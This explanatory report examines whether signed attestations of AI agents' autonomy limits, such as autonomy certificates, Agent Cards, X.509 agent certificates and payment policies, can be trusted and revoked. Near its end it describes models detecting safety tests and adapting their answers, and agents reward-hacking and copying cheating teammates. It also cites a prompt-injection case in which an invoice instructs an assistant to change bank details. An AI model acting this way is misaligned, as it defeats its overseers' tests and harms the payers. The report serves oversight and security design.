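# Can machine-readable attestations of AI agent autonomy limits be trusted and revoked?

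## What is a signed attestation of an AI agent's autonomy limits?

A signed attestation of an AI agent's autonomy limits is a digital document that sets out how far the agent may act without a human. Its issuer, the person or organisation vouching for the contents, adds a cryptographic signature so that other software can check who issued the document and whether anyone has altered it since. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposed one version, the autonomy certificate, and several other designs have followed.

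For example, a company might use an AI agent to search suppliers' catalogues, negotiate prices, order machine parts and pay for them. The only limit in the agent's attestation is that a person at the company must approve each payment before the agent makes it. The seller's own agent, which takes orders, reads the attestation before reserving stock, because a payment that a person has approved is less likely to end in a dispute. Retailers are split over how far to let shopping agents into their sites, and Amazon blocks outside agents, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026).

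### Agents and levels of autonomy

*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found that researchers have no settled definition of an AI agent. OpenAI's definition stresses finishing tasks independently on a user's behalf, while Anthropic's stresses the model's control over its own steps and tools. Most definitions include an AI model that is connected to tools and can take a series of actions towards a goal. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the model plans a step, acts, observes the result and repeats. Software around the model, called the harness, turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back.

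The harness can also hold an action until someone approves it. For example, when the purchasing agent's model requests a €4,000 payment to a supplier, the harness may wait for a person's approval instead of sending the request straight to the bank. The developer may instead instruct the model to ask first, but then the limit depends on the model following its instructions. The same sentence in an attestation could describe either arrangement, even though they are not equally hard to break.

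Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which a developer has designed an agent to operate without its user's involvement. They divide it into five levels, each named after the user's role. The table applies these levels to the purchasing agent.

| Level | User's role | The purchasing agent at this level | Control left to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Suggests suppliers when the buyer asks; the buyer plans and pays | Directs all the work |
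| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the parts list with the buyer, and both work through it | Edits the plan, takes over any task |
| 3 | Consultant | Runs the search and the negotiation, and asks the buyer about preferences | Comments, requests changes, pauses the agent |
| 4 | Approver | Picks the supplier and the terms, then stops for a yes or no | Approves or rejects, supplies passwords |
| 5 | Observer | Buys and pays with no one's involvement | Reads the logs, uses an emergency off-switch |

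The agent in the example loosely fits level 4, where the user approves consequential actions. The payment rule excludes level 5 but not the lower levels, where agents also stop for approval. Level 4 doesn't guarantee the payment rule either, because the agent has to identify which actions are consequential, and Feng and colleagues list that as an open problem. "Level 4" alone would therefore give the seller's agent less information than the sentence about payments does.

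In this framework, the "user" is whoever makes the initial request, human or AI. If the company's planning software asks the purchasing agent to buy parts, that software is the user, and its approval satisfies level 4 with no person involved. Even a human approver may contribute little, because disengaged users can end up rubber-stamping requests, as Feng and colleagues warn.

They treat the level of autonomy as the developer's decision, separate from the agent's capability. They hold the model, tools and environment fixed and vary only how the agent involves its user. A developer can make a strong model stop before every step, or let a weak one run unattended on a narrow job. They also distinguish autonomy from the range of actions an agent can take. An agent with only a calculator might run all day without supervision, while one with many tools might keep asking for feedback.

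Existing products give this view some support. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) applied the five levels to 30 agents, using public information rather than experiments. They rated OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent at levels 2 to 4, noting that it needs the user's approval at checkout. They rated Perplexity's browser agent Comet, which runs by itself once a user has started it, at levels 4 to 5. Nearly all the agents in the index rely on three families of models (GPT, Claude and Gemini), so differences between models are unlikely to explain all of the variation in autonomy. Many products also cover several levels, which is a reason for an attestation to state a maximum, as the autonomy certificate does.

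In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues at ExxonMobil (2026) use one scale for what an agent can do and another for what the organisation allows, and permission cannot exceed capability. They compare the agent to an employee who could do a job alone but still has to ask first. They object that the five user roles come with no method for assessing an agent's capability or the consequences of giving it more freedom. The objection has some force here, because a purchasing agent that can waste €40 may sit at the same level as one that can waste €4 million.

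Some later work uses the same five levels, including *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) and *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026). Other scales number their levels differently, so an attestation has to name its scale as well as its level. The purchasing agent is at level 4 on Feng and colleagues' scale and at A3 on Zheng and colleagues' scale, where A2 agents only give advice. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) would put it at A2, where consequential actions wait for human approval.

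### Signatures, certificates and chains of trust

A digital signature depends on a pair of mathematically related keys. The issuer keeps the private key secret and makes the public key available to everyone. To sign the purchasing agent's attestation, the issuer's software runs the text through a hash function, which condenses it into a short digest, and computes the signature from the digest and the private key. The seller's agent computes the digest again from the text it received and tests it against the signature with the public key. Writing *m* for the text, *H* for the hash function and *σ* for the signature:

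*σ* = Sign(private key, *H*(*m*))

Verify(public key, *H*(*m*), *σ*) = true or false

If someone changes "before each payment" to "before payments above €50,000", the digest changes and the test fails. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), the US federal standard, describes digital signatures as evidence of who signed and a way to detect unauthorised changes. Both uses depend on the private key staying secret.

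The seller's agent also has to check whose public key it is using. Web browsers do this with certificates. When a shopper opens a site over HTTPS, the site sends a certificate, signed by a certificate authority (CA), that ties its domain name to its public key. A CA is a company or other body that checks applicants and signs certificates. The CA is the issuer, the website is the subject, and the shopper's browser, which reads the certificate and acts on it, is the relying party. According to APNIC's *Revocation of X.509 certificates* (2026), the CA undertakes that it has followed its own published procedures and satisfied itself that the key's holder meets certain criteria. For an ordinary website, the main criterion is control of the domain name, which a dishonest shop can meet as easily as an honest one.

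Browsers keep a small set of root certificates, called a trust store, rather than a list of every site's key, and connect each site to one of the roots through a chain. The CA uses its root key to sign an intermediate certificate, and uses the intermediate's key to sign the site's certificate, known as the leaf. The browser checks the leaf's signature with the intermediate's public key and the intermediate's signature with the root's, and accepts the chain if the root is in its trust store. Cooper's *PKIX Certificate and CRL Profile* (2008), the internet standard for these certificates, contains the full validation procedure. Let's Encrypt, one of the largest CAs, has signed leaf certificates with intermediates named E5 and E6, which lead up to its roots ISRG Root X1 and ISRG Root X2. It supplies the chain to X1 by default because more trust stores include that root.

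APNIC calls this arrangement transitive trust. If Alice trusts everything Bob does, and Bob trusts Carol, then Alice can trust Carol. That condition is hard to meet, because one careless signature anywhere in the chain undermines the certificates below it.

Each certificate also has a start date and an expiry date. In April 2026, Let's Encrypt's certificates lasted 90 days, whereas one or two years had been typical before it entered the market. Sometimes a certificate has to be revoked, meaning declared invalid before its expiry date, because someone has stolen the private key, the CA made a mistake, or the subject has stopped the activity it covers.

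A website's certificate is public, so anyone can copy and present it. The website must therefore also show that it holds the matching private key. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) describes an equivalent test for agents, in which the verifier picks a message, the agent signs it, and the verifier checks the signature against the agent's registered public key. Without such a test, any program could present the purchasing agent's attestation as its own.

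In the example, the issuer might be a testing organisation, the subject is the purchasing agent, and the relying party is the seller's agent. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, has a general format for such signed claims, called verifiable credentials. *Verifiable Credentials Overview v1.1* (Alkhraishi, Andrieu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the system relies on verifiers being able to tell whether an issuer is recognised for a particular task. A CA that is good at checking domain names has not shown that it can test agents, so the seller's agent could not simply reuse a browser's trust store.

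### Four claims that are easy to confuse

The seller's agent may need to check who the purchasing agent is, what its owner permits, what a tester observed it doing, and what software it is running at that moment. These are separate claims, and a signature on one is not evidence for the others.

An agent's identity is the easiest thing to establish. ChatGPT Agent was the only product in the index by Staufer and colleagues that signed its web requests, which lets a website confirm that a request came from the agent. The signature does not show whether a person approved a purchase.

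The agent's owner grants permission. In *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment protocol, a person signs a certificate with an expiry date and the largest amount the agent may spend on its own. Ganesan (2026), in *Agent Authenticator*, proposes a signed mandate that lists, among other things, the actions that need fresh approval. In that design, each request carries two separate marks, one for "within its mandate" and one for "a human approved this specific action". This distinction helps a seller, who cares more about the payment at hand than about company policy. Similarly, in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (2026), holding a credential or running approved code does not prove that a given request complies with the policy.

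A tester's finding describes how an agent behaved under test conditions. "The agent asked for approval in all 200 trial purchases" can be true even if the agent's owner never set any rule. An agent can also break a rule that its owner did set. The autonomy certificate combines a permission with a test finding. Feng and colleagues describe it as stating the highest level at which the agent is permitted to operate, but a third party issues it based on evidence that the agent behaves at that level and no higher. If the agent oversteps, readers who treat the certificate as a permission will draw different conclusions from those who treat it as a test result.

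None of this shows what is running now. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) points out that an agent can present valid credentials while running a compromised model. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) describes an operator's system in which someone has quietly swapped the model. The system's records can be well formed and correctly signed but still wrong about what ran. The usual remedy is remote attestation, in which a chip measures the software and signs the measurement with a key that the software cannot extract. Even then, the seller's agent can verify only that the software matches a known version. The tester has to determine whether that version asks before it pays.

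For any of these claims, a valid signature proves that the holder of the issuer's key signed exactly this text. If the key is still secret, the text came from the issuer and nobody has altered it. The signature does not make the text correct. As W3C's *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (2024) states, "Verifiability of a credential does not imply the truth of claims encoded therein." The signature also does not constrain what the agent does next. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) proposes attaching a mathematical proof to selected actions to show that they meet stated constraints. That could work for a spending cap, which a program can check, but it is harder to see how a proof could show whether the person approving a payment had read the order.

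### How an attestation can fail

The seller's agent can check the signature correctly and still be misled. The purchasing agent may have asked for approval in every trial, but the test may have missed a situation in which it would pay without asking. Or the test was sound, but the company has since changed the agent by giving it a new model or an extra payment tool. Feng and colleagues say that such changes can invalidate the certificate until the developer renews it, but the old document and its signature still look the same.

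An attacker who steals the issuer's key, or tricks the issuer into signing, can produce a false attestation that passes every check. The issuer can revoke it after discovering the problem, but the parties that rely on it won't find out immediately. APNIC found that one of Let's Encrypt's published lists of revoked certificates left a nine-day window in which a relying party might not learn of a revocation.

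The usefulness of an attestation also depends on how the agent receiving it responds. The seller's agent may skip the signature check, or treat a limit on payments as a reason to trust the purchasing agent with customer data. An issuer that signs carelessly may face no penalty. On the web, browser makers can remove a careless certificate authority from their trust stores, and its certificates then stop working for most visitors. An issuer of autonomy attestations faces a comparable penalty only if enough relying parties stop accepting its signature.

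## What do the published proposals attest, and who signs?

The published proposals differ in who vouches for the agent. An outside tester does so for an autonomy certificate. In other designs, the signer is the agent's developer, its owner, or a certificate authority that has checked little more than the owner's name and domain.

### The autonomy certificate

In Feng and colleagues' proposal, the maximum level in an autonomy certificate applies only to one environment and one set of technical specifications, such as the model, prompts and tools. The purchasing agent's certificate might set a maximum of level 4 for a named model with certain payment and email tools, running inside the company's ordering system. The certificate would be stored with the agent's other metadata, where developers and other agents can read it.

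To obtain a certificate, the developer gives the issuer a working copy of the agent, deployed privately for testing, and an autonomy case. An autonomy case is an argument, backed by evidence, that the agent behaves at a stated level and no higher. Feng and colleagues model it on the safety case, which states the objectives a system must meet to count as safe, the arguments and evidence that it meets them, and the scope within which they hold. For the purchasing agent, one objective might be that no payment leaves without approval. The developer could argue that the harness holds every payment request until a person answers it, and offer the harness's code and logs of trial purchases as evidence. The scope might exclude suppliers' own websites, where the agent could pay with a saved card.

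The issuer then runs private tests to see whether the agent meets the objectives in the case. If it does, the issuer grants a certificate for the level the developer argued for. If it doesn't, the issuer tells the developer and asks for a new version of the agent, the case or both. Feng and colleagues also sketch an assisted evaluation for measuring an agent's level, in which a standby user gives the agent more and more help until it succeeds.

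To renew the certificate after a change, the developer repeats the same procedure, although a minor update may get a quicker review. Even modest changes require renewal, and Feng and colleagues give the examples of adding a tool that can edit a database and moving from a document editor to a shared whiteboard.

They say the issuer could be a government agency such as the UK AI Security Institute, a nonprofit such as the evaluation group METR, or a company. They don't discuss who would pay for the tests or choose the issuer.

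Feng and colleagues propose that developers use the certificates in their own risk assessments. A developer could test long-term planning harder in an agent certified at level 4 or 5, and concentrate at level 2 or 3 on the parts that decide when to ask the user. They also want to improve AI companies' safety frameworks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which set some risk thresholds by whether a model can complete a task on its own. They imagine a level 5 agent that earns revenue unaided and a level 4 agent that fails the same test because it needs its user's approval. The level 4 agent looks safer by this test, but the risks are similar if the user can approve with one click. By the same reasoning, a low level on a certificate is weak evidence that an agent is safe.

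Certificates could also help engineers combine agents. A system of only level 1 agents would stall because every agent would be waiting for instructions, while level 5 agents might communicate so little that people would struggle to steer or audit them. Forgery becomes a concern when some of the agents come from other developers. A developer planning tests of its own agent can check its own records, but the seller's agent in the example has only the certificate.

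The essay describes how to issue and renew a certificate, but not how to revoke one, detect a forgery or settle a dispute. It also specifies no file format, signature scheme or expiry date. Suppose the issuer learns, a month after the tests, that the purchasing agent pays without asking whenever a supplier marks an invoice "overdue". The issuer has no defined way to withdraw the certificate, and the seller's agent has nowhere to check whether it has been withdrawn. A supplier who noticed the problem first would not know where to report it. A developer whose agent fails the tests can resubmit it, but cannot appeal.

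### Agent Cards

Agents already exchange a simpler document, the Agent Card. It is part of Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that began at Google and lets agents from different companies find each other and pass on tasks. According to *A2A v1.0*, a developer guide (Ghumare, 2026), the Linux Foundation now governs the protocol, and version 1.0 dates from March 2026.

A card is a file in JSON, a common text format for structured data, at a fixed location on the agent's server. According to specification.website's *A2A agent cards*, the card must list the agent's name, description and version, the addresses where others can reach it, the formats it accepts and returns, its capabilities (protocol features such as push notifications) and its skills. A skill is a named ability with a description and some tags. Google Cloud defines skills as actions the agent is "highly likely to succeed at".

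A skill therefore describes what an agent can do. "Orders machine parts" doesn't show the seller's agent who approves the payment, and specification.website lists no required or optional field for an autonomy level. The developer could write the payment rule into the free-text description, but the other side's software would then have to interpret a sentence. Ghumare points out that skills already have this problem because A2A gives them no standard meaning, so matching a task to an agent takes either a call to a model or a routing table that the developer maintains.

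Cards also go to the wrong party in the purchasing example. An agent publishes a card so that clients can send it work, and a client fetches the card before sending any. The purchasing agent is the client when it places an order, so it reads the seller's card. The seller's agent would see a card for the purchasing agent only if the buyer's company published one and the seller looked for it.

A2A handles human approval separately, while a task is running. An agent that needs a credential or a person's consent can move the task into a state called "authorization required" and explain what it needs. If the client is an agent working for someone else, it can pass the request on to them. Entering this state does not authorise anything, and it shows only that an agent asked on this occasion, whereas an attestation of the payment rule would have to cover every occasion.

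Signing a card takes one more step than signing plain text. Two programs can write the same JSON data with the fields in a different order or with different spacing, and the hashes would then differ even though the content is the same. The signer's software therefore puts the card into a canonical form first, with the fields in a fixed order and no optional spaces. Writing *C* for this step and ‖ for joining two texts, and leaving any existing signatures out of the card:

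*σ* = Sign(private key, *H*(header ‖ *C*(card)))

The signature uses the standard JSON Web Signature format. Its header identifies the algorithm and the key, and can include an address for fetching the public key. To verify the card, a client removes the signatures, rebuilds the canonical text and checks the signatures against it.

The signer is normally whoever runs the agent. Bernstein, a system for running agents, signs its card with its own key and publishes the matching public key. Ghumare warns that a signature protects the card's integrity but doesn't settle identity, so after checking it, the client must still decide whether to deal with the organisation behind the key.

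Signing is also optional. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* reports that, under the specification, cards may carry signatures and clients should verify any that are present. The article leaves the handling of revoked keys and cards to each operator's trust policy. *Card Signing*, part of the documentation for the agent-building framework AG2, describes signing and verifying as separate options that a developer has to turn on. The checks on published cards described in Lumar's *A2A agent card* accept unsigned cards. Google Cloud's *AgentCard* documents a trimmed card with five fields, none of which holds a signature.

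### Agent certificates in IETF drafts

Other proposals would put an agent's limits into X.509 certificates, the format that websites use. These proposals are Internet-Drafts, posted with the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. An individual draft is one person's proposal, and it lapses after six months unless the author updates it. Under the IETF's standard notice, it is inappropriate to cite a draft as anything but "work in progress". "Standards Track" on the cover is the status the author hopes the draft will reach. *SD Agent*, a draft design for signed Agent Cards that reveal only selected fields, is already inactive because another draft has replaced it.

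Sharif (2026), in *X.509 Certificate Profile for Autonomous AI Agent Identity*, adds a block of agent data to an ordinary certificate. It names the organisation that owns the agent and the platform that runs it, lists the actions the agent may take, and can limit how many times the agent may pass its authority on to further agents. It can also give the address of a kill switch that stops the agent. A trust level from 0 to 4 sets a maximum:

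| Trust level | What the agent may do |
|---|---|
| 0, Unknown | Read and monitor |
| 1, Registered | Also search, summarise and send alerts |
| 2, Verified | Also send messages and create or change data |
| 3, Trusted | Also pay, transfer money and approve purchase orders |
| 4, Critical | Also delete, deploy and make large payments, each with a person's approval |

These levels rank actions by their consequences, so a higher level does not necessarily mean more autonomy. A level 3 agent may pay without asking anyone, while a level 4 agent must get approval for the gravest actions but can still make ordinary payments alone. One problem Sharif sets out to solve is the lack of a standard way to state that payments above a threshold need human approval. However, the certificate has no field for the threshold, and the draft does not specify what amount counts as large. The purchasing agent's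 rule that a person must approve every payment could be included only if the buyer and seller had agreed on a private name for it in the list of actions.

A certificate authority signs the result. It must check that the request comes from a platform authorised to act for the owner, that the owner controls the domain in the agent's name, and that the listed actions follow the naming rules. It need not check that the list is accurate. Sharif leaves that check to the platform and the relying party. If the list is empty, only the trust level restricts the agent, and Sharif advises against empty lists in production.

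The draft also still contains errors that would affect software. For example, two sections give the block of agent data different identifying numbers, so a program written from one section would not recognise certificates made from the other.

*Agent Public Key Infrastructure (APKI)* (Sharif, 2026), a separate draft from April, proposes more detailed certificates. They can name the agent's model, list each permitted tool with a spending limit per transaction and per period, and trace a chain of delegation back to a person. A seller can see from the spending limit how much the agent may spend, but not whether anyone looks at the order first.

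In place of levels, APKI gives each agent a trust score from 0 to 100. A new agent can earn up to 30 points for the strength of the evidence about it, 20 for its organisation's reputation, 15 for the origin of its model and 15 for checks on its code. The remaining 20 depend on its history. An agent with no record can thus reach 80, which is just enough for the top tier, where agents may handle money and production systems. The score falls while nobody reports good behaviour:

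current score = max(0, last score − decay rate × hours elapsed)

An idle agent's score falls by two points an hour at the rate Sharif calls typical, so a score of 80 drops to 60 after ten hours. The certificates last one hour by default, so the agent would lose only two points before needing a new one. The score is closer to a credit rating than to an autonomy limit, and Sharif makes that comparison too.

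APKI's most useful idea for a relying party is a field that records what kind of evidence supports the agent's declared capabilities. The options are the agent's own declaration, a check by the CA, an independent audit, or enforcement by secure hardware. The certificate has one such field for the whole set of capabilities, so an issuer can't mark the spending limit as audited and the rest as self-declared. In this design each organisation also runs a CA for its own agents, so a company that tests its own purchasing agent could truthfully label the capabilities "checked by the CA".

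*AGTP Agent Certificate Extension* (Hood, 2026) defines a certificate for the proposed Agent Transfer Protocol. In the basic protocol, each request contains the agent's own statement of who it is, who owns it and what it may do. The extension puts the same information in a certificate so that a server can compare the two. The server reads the list of permitted actions once per connection and then rejects any request outside it. Before signing, the issuer must check that the list doesn't exceed what the agent's founding document grants. That check would catch an agent claiming more authority than its owner gave it, but it only compares documents and doesn't involve observing the agent's behavior.

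Hood and Sharif also differ on how to handle software that can't process the new data. An X.509 certificate can mark an extra field as critical, which means that a program that can't process the field must reject the certificate. Hood marks the owner and the permitted actions as critical. Sharif marks the agent data as non-critical so that existing software keeps working, but an older program will then accept the certificate and ignore the limits in it.

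The same number can also mean different things in different proposals. Hood defines three trust tiers, with the strictest identity checks at tier 1 and experimental agents at tier 3. In Sharif's certificate profile, a value of 3 allows an agent to move money.

*Agent Identity URI Scheme* (Rodriguez, 2026), a research paper rather than an IETF draft, proposes signed tokens with a similar weakness. An organisation signs a token that ties an agent's name to the kinds of work it may do, written as paths such as "workflow/approval/invoice". The token expires, and the issuer can restrict it to one named recipient, which would stop a seller from accepting a token meant for someone else. Rodriguez showed that such paths could describe all 369 tools in a sample from five agent frameworks, but not that they could express conditions on an agent's authority. The paper gives authority over transactions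 "up to $10,000" as an example of a claim that needs proof, yet the token has no field for an amount.

### Limits that the agent's own software enforces

Two further designs connect the signed document to software that can block the agent. *A2AS* (Neelou, Novikov and colleagues, 2025) proposes a security layer for agents that includes behavior certificates, which list the tools, files and other resources an agent may use. The developer can supply a certificate with the agent, or the organisation using the agent can inspect the agent and sign a certificate itself. Software running alongside the agent then checks each tool call and file request against the list. It could, for example, let the agent read certain files but not change them, or run only approved commands.

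The purchasing agent's payment rule would probably end up outside the certificate. In one of Neelou and colleagues' scenarios, an AI assistant processes invoices, one of which contains an attacker's hidden instruction to change the supplier's bank account. The behavior certificate limits the assistant to reading, so it can't schedule payments. The requirement that a person confirm bank details is instead a "codified policy", which the framework inserts into the text that the model reads. This leaves the model to make payment depend on a person's approval, and Neelou and colleagues acknowledge that models may interpret such policies differently or follow them only in part.

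Behavior certificates also have a different audience, mainly the software that controls the agent. Neelou and colleagues compare them to the access policies a company sets for its own cloud accounts. They do not describe how a seller at another company would obtain a certificate or decide whether to trust its signer, nor do they describe an expiry date or revocation. They warn that a badly configured certificate can give a false sense of security.

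*AESP*, the payment protocol in which a person signs a spending limit for an agent, comes closest to the rule in the example. The owner sets a separate limit for each currency or other asset, and a limit of zero would make every payment need approval. The identity certificate that states the limit also contains the public keys of the agent and its owner, the agent's capabilities and a hash of the owner's full spending policy. A seller can use the hash to check that a policy it receives is the right one, but not to read the policy's rules.

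When the agent tries to pay, a policy engine checks the amount, the time of day, the recipient, the payment network, the payment method, whether this is the agent's first payment, the balance that would remain, and the daily, weekly and monthly budgets. A payment that passes all eight checks goes through, and any other goes to the owner, who has 30 minutes by default to respond. An owner can have several policies in force at once, and a payment needs to satisfy only one of them, so a loosely worded policy can allow payments that a strict one would block. If one policy allows payments of up to €100 to any supplier and another allows €5,000 to a particular supplier, the agent has both permissions.

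The guarantee holds only if the agent can't use the signing key without going through the policy engine, for example by calling the signing functions directly. Whoever installs the software has to block any such route, and a seller can't tell from the certificate whether they did.

### Comparing the claims

The table compares the main schemes. "Status check" means a relying party asks the issuer whether a certificate is still valid.

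| Scheme | Claim | Signer | Evidence behind the claim | Expiry | Revocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy certificate, Feng and colleagues | The agent operates at or below a stated level, with given specifications and environment | Third party | Autonomy case and the issuer's private tests | None stated; renewal after changes | No procedure |
| A2A Agent Card | Name, addresses, protocol features, skills | The agent's operator, if anyone | None required | No field listed | Left to each operator's trust policy |
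| Certificate profile, Sharif | Trust level, permitted actions, limit on delegation | CA | Checks on the owner and its domain; none required on the actions | From 1 hour to 365 days | Status check, revocation list, kill switch |
| APKI, Sharif | Trust score, permitted tools, spending limits, model | The organisation's own CA | Anything from self-declaration to an outside audit, with a field stating which | 1 hour by default | Status check, revocation list |
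| AGTP certificate, Hood | Owner, permitted actions, trust tier | CA, which may be the platform that registers the agent | Match with the agent's founding document | 90 days at most, as a recommendation | Status check, revocation list, broadcast notice |
| A2AS behavior certificate, Neelou and colleagues | Permitted tools, files and commands | Developer or the organisation using the agent | The organisation's inspection, if it signs | None described | None described |
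| Identity certificate, *AESP* | Largest payment without approval, capabilities | The agent's owner | The owner's own decision | Date in the certificate | Owner can freeze the agent |

Most of these documents record what an owner permits an agent to do. The owner sets the spending limit in an AESP certificate, so nobody has to test whether the limit is true, only whether the agent will keep to it. An Agent Card is the operator's description of its own product. The operator may know the agent better than any outsider, but it has a reason to describe the agent favorably because it wants customers. The third party behind an autonomy certificate has less reason to do so, though it has seen only one version of the agent.

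Suppose the purchasing agent pays €4,000 without asking anyone. An AESP certificate with a limit of zero would still accurately record what the owner allowed, and the fault would lie with the agent or the software around it. If the agent's card said "always asks before paying", the operator would have misdescribed its product. An autonomy certificate based on the same rule would also be wrong, but the first place to look for the error would be the tests or a change made after them. In AESP the owner can freeze the agent, and an operator can edit the card, but the third party that issues an autonomy certificate has no established way to withdraw its finding.

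In Sharif's certificate profile, the CA signs both the owner's name and the list of permitted actions, but it has to verify only the name. A relying party used to web certificates, where the CA has checked the main fact, could mistake a platform's unchecked statement for an independent finding. APKI's evidence field would help, provided that the relying party reads it and remembers who runs the CA.

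### What exists in late 2026

Agent Cards are in use. The A2A project maintains software kits in six languages, and both the Python and JavaScript kits can sign and verify cards. The JavaScript kit reached version 1.0 on July 22, 2026, four months after the specification, so companies will probably run a mixture of versions for some time. A signed card is still a self-description, and it has no standard field for autonomy.

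Sharif cites a March 2026 survey by HID Global, a security company, in which 16% of enterprises said they issue certificates to their agents. The figure doesn't show what those certificates contain. Sharif cites it while arguing that no standard for agent certificates exists, so it is poor evidence that companies already use them to state autonomy limits.

The X.509 designs are all individual proposals. Sharif's certificate profile expires on January 26, 2027, and Hood's draft expires on December 30, 2026. The April version of APKI expired on October 10. Hood's design includes a public log of certificates, which is not yet operating. Hood warns that pending patent applications may cover parts of the design, but offers a royalty-free licence.

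AESP has open-source code with 208 software tests. It aims to block at least 90% of unauthorised payments automatically while stopping or escalating no more than 5% of legitimate ones, but results from the experiment testing this have not been published. The A2AS paper describes a software module for behavior certificates, but in September 2025 Neelou and colleagues still listed the certificates' schemas as needing further research.

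The autonomy certificate is only a proposal. Feng and colleagues name organisations that could issue one, but they don't report that any has agreed to do so or that any agent has been through the procedure.

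## Can a tester show that an agent stays within a stated limit?

A tester can make a strong case that an agent stays within a limit if the software around the model enforces that limit. If the limit depends on the model's behavior, testing can only estimate how often the agent breaks it under the test conditions, even if nobody has changed the agent since the test.

### Assisted evaluation

Ordinary benchmarks score whether an agent completes a task, so they don't show how much it involves its user. Feng and colleagues therefore propose assisted evaluation, in which the agent has a standby user, either a person or another AI agent. The tester sets a pass mark, the threshold *T*, and runs the same tasks in rounds:

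1. The user gives no help. If the agent reaches *T*, the tester rates it at level 5.
2. If it falls short, the tester repeats the tasks with a user who does what a level 4 user would do, such as approving or rejecting actions. The user logs each intervention.
3. Each further round adds the kind of help that belongs to the next level down, until the agent reaches *T*.
4. The tester reads the log and assigns the level that matches the help the agent needed.

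Suppose a tester gives the purchasing agent 20 orders and sets *T* at 90%, or 18 orders completed correctly. The results below are invented.

| Round | Help from the user | Orders completed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 11 (55%) | Below *T* |
| 2 | Approvals, rejections and passwords | 15 (75%) | Below *T* |
| 3 | Also feedback and answers about preferences | 19 (95%) | Passes, so level 3 |

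Placing an agent at level 1 takes five rounds of testing. To save money, Feng and colleagues suggest starting at the level the tester expects, then giving less help if the agent passes and more if it fails.

This procedure finds the least help an agent needs to succeed, whereas an autonomy certificate states that the agent will not act above a certain level. In round 1 of the example, the agent completed and paid for 11 orders with nobody there to approve anything. It gets a level 3 rating only because it failed at the other nine. A seller who read "maximum level 3" would expect a person to have taken part in each purchase, but the tester's own results contradict that.

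Writing *s*(*ℓ*) for the agent's score when the user gives the help that belongs to level *ℓ*, and *L* for the level on the certificate:

measured level = the highest *ℓ* for which *s*(*ℓ*) ≥ *T*

certified claim: level of behavior in run *r* ≤ *L*, for every run *r*

A weak model lowers an agent's measured autonomy level without stopping the agent from acting alone. Two agents with identical harnesses could get different ratings because one has a better model, even though Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as separate from capability.

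The method works better when the agent can't proceed without its user. If the harness holds every payment until a person answers, the purchasing agent completes no orders in round 1, no matter how good its model is. It can then pass in round 2 and earn a level 4 rating that reflects its design.

Assisted evaluation need not be the only evidence, because the issuer's private tests could look for unapproved payments directly.

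### Reading the agent's code

Cihon and colleagues proposed in 2025 that testers assess autonomy by inspecting an agent's code. Feng and colleagues accept that inspection costs less than running the agent and avoids the risk of damage, but they would use it only as a preliminary check because code doesn't capture how the agent and its user interact.

An inspector could check whether the purchasing agent's code requires approval before every payment, but the code would not show whether the agent describes each order fairly when it asks for approval. If the developer has only written "ask before paying" in the prompt, reading the prompt won't show the inspector how often the model follows that instruction.

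Running the agent shows only how it behaves in the situations that come up during the test. Trial purchases might never include an invoice marked "overdue". An inspector could find a special rule for such invoices if a programmer had written one, but not a tendency to pay them quickly that the model had learned.

### Why test results may not carry over

The most direct test of the payment rule is to count unapproved payments in trial purchases. Suppose a tester finds none in 200 trials. If the trials are independent and resemble real orders, the usual 95% upper limit on the breach rate *p* is the value at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

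(1 − *p*)²⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 1.5%

An agent with that breach rate would make about 15 unapproved payments in 1,000 orders. To lower the upper limit on the breach rate to one in 10,000, the tester would need about 30,000 trials without a breach.

The trials also have to cover the situations that matter. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) compared automated ways of writing test scenarios for agents in finance, insurance and healthcare, checking 1,800 scenarios against 125 regulatory requirements. Scenarios based on a formal description of each industry's rules reached 48.3% regulatory coverage, compared with 33.1% for scenarios based on imagined customers, so even the better method left large gaps.

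Tuan and Sanyal also describe a Vietnamese bank whose agent processed 27 new-customer cases correctly but missed two matches with a UN sanctions list. Testing in simulation traced the misses to a rule that dropped the accents from Vietnamese names, a fault that the 27 correct cases had not revealed.

A model may also recognise that it is in a test. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered, in 96% of cases, that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developer intends. This doesn't mean that the model acted on the suspicion, but the remaining 4% of cases give a tester little chance to compare its behaviour with and without it. If the model is equally suspicious during real work, its test behaviour might carry over, but the tester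 would need evidence from real work to know.

OpenAI has reported a similar problem with its newer models, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Inconsistent data or tool responses can reveal that a scenario is a test. The purchasing agent might recognize a test if a supplier has no website and no other customers.

Testers often run an agent alone, but the purchasing agent's job is to deal with other agents, and a solo test would miss any cheating it picks up from them. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six models. The agents could cheat by passing an automated check without properly doing the task. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it, at a rate of 94% when the teammate's cheat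 had succeeded. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. These agents could see a shared record of each other's work, which a buyer and a seller normally don't have, so the effect may be weaker between companies.

### Measured rates of breaking limits

Several tests have measured how often agents cross a boundary. None measured an autonomy level, but they show how reliably current models keep to limits.

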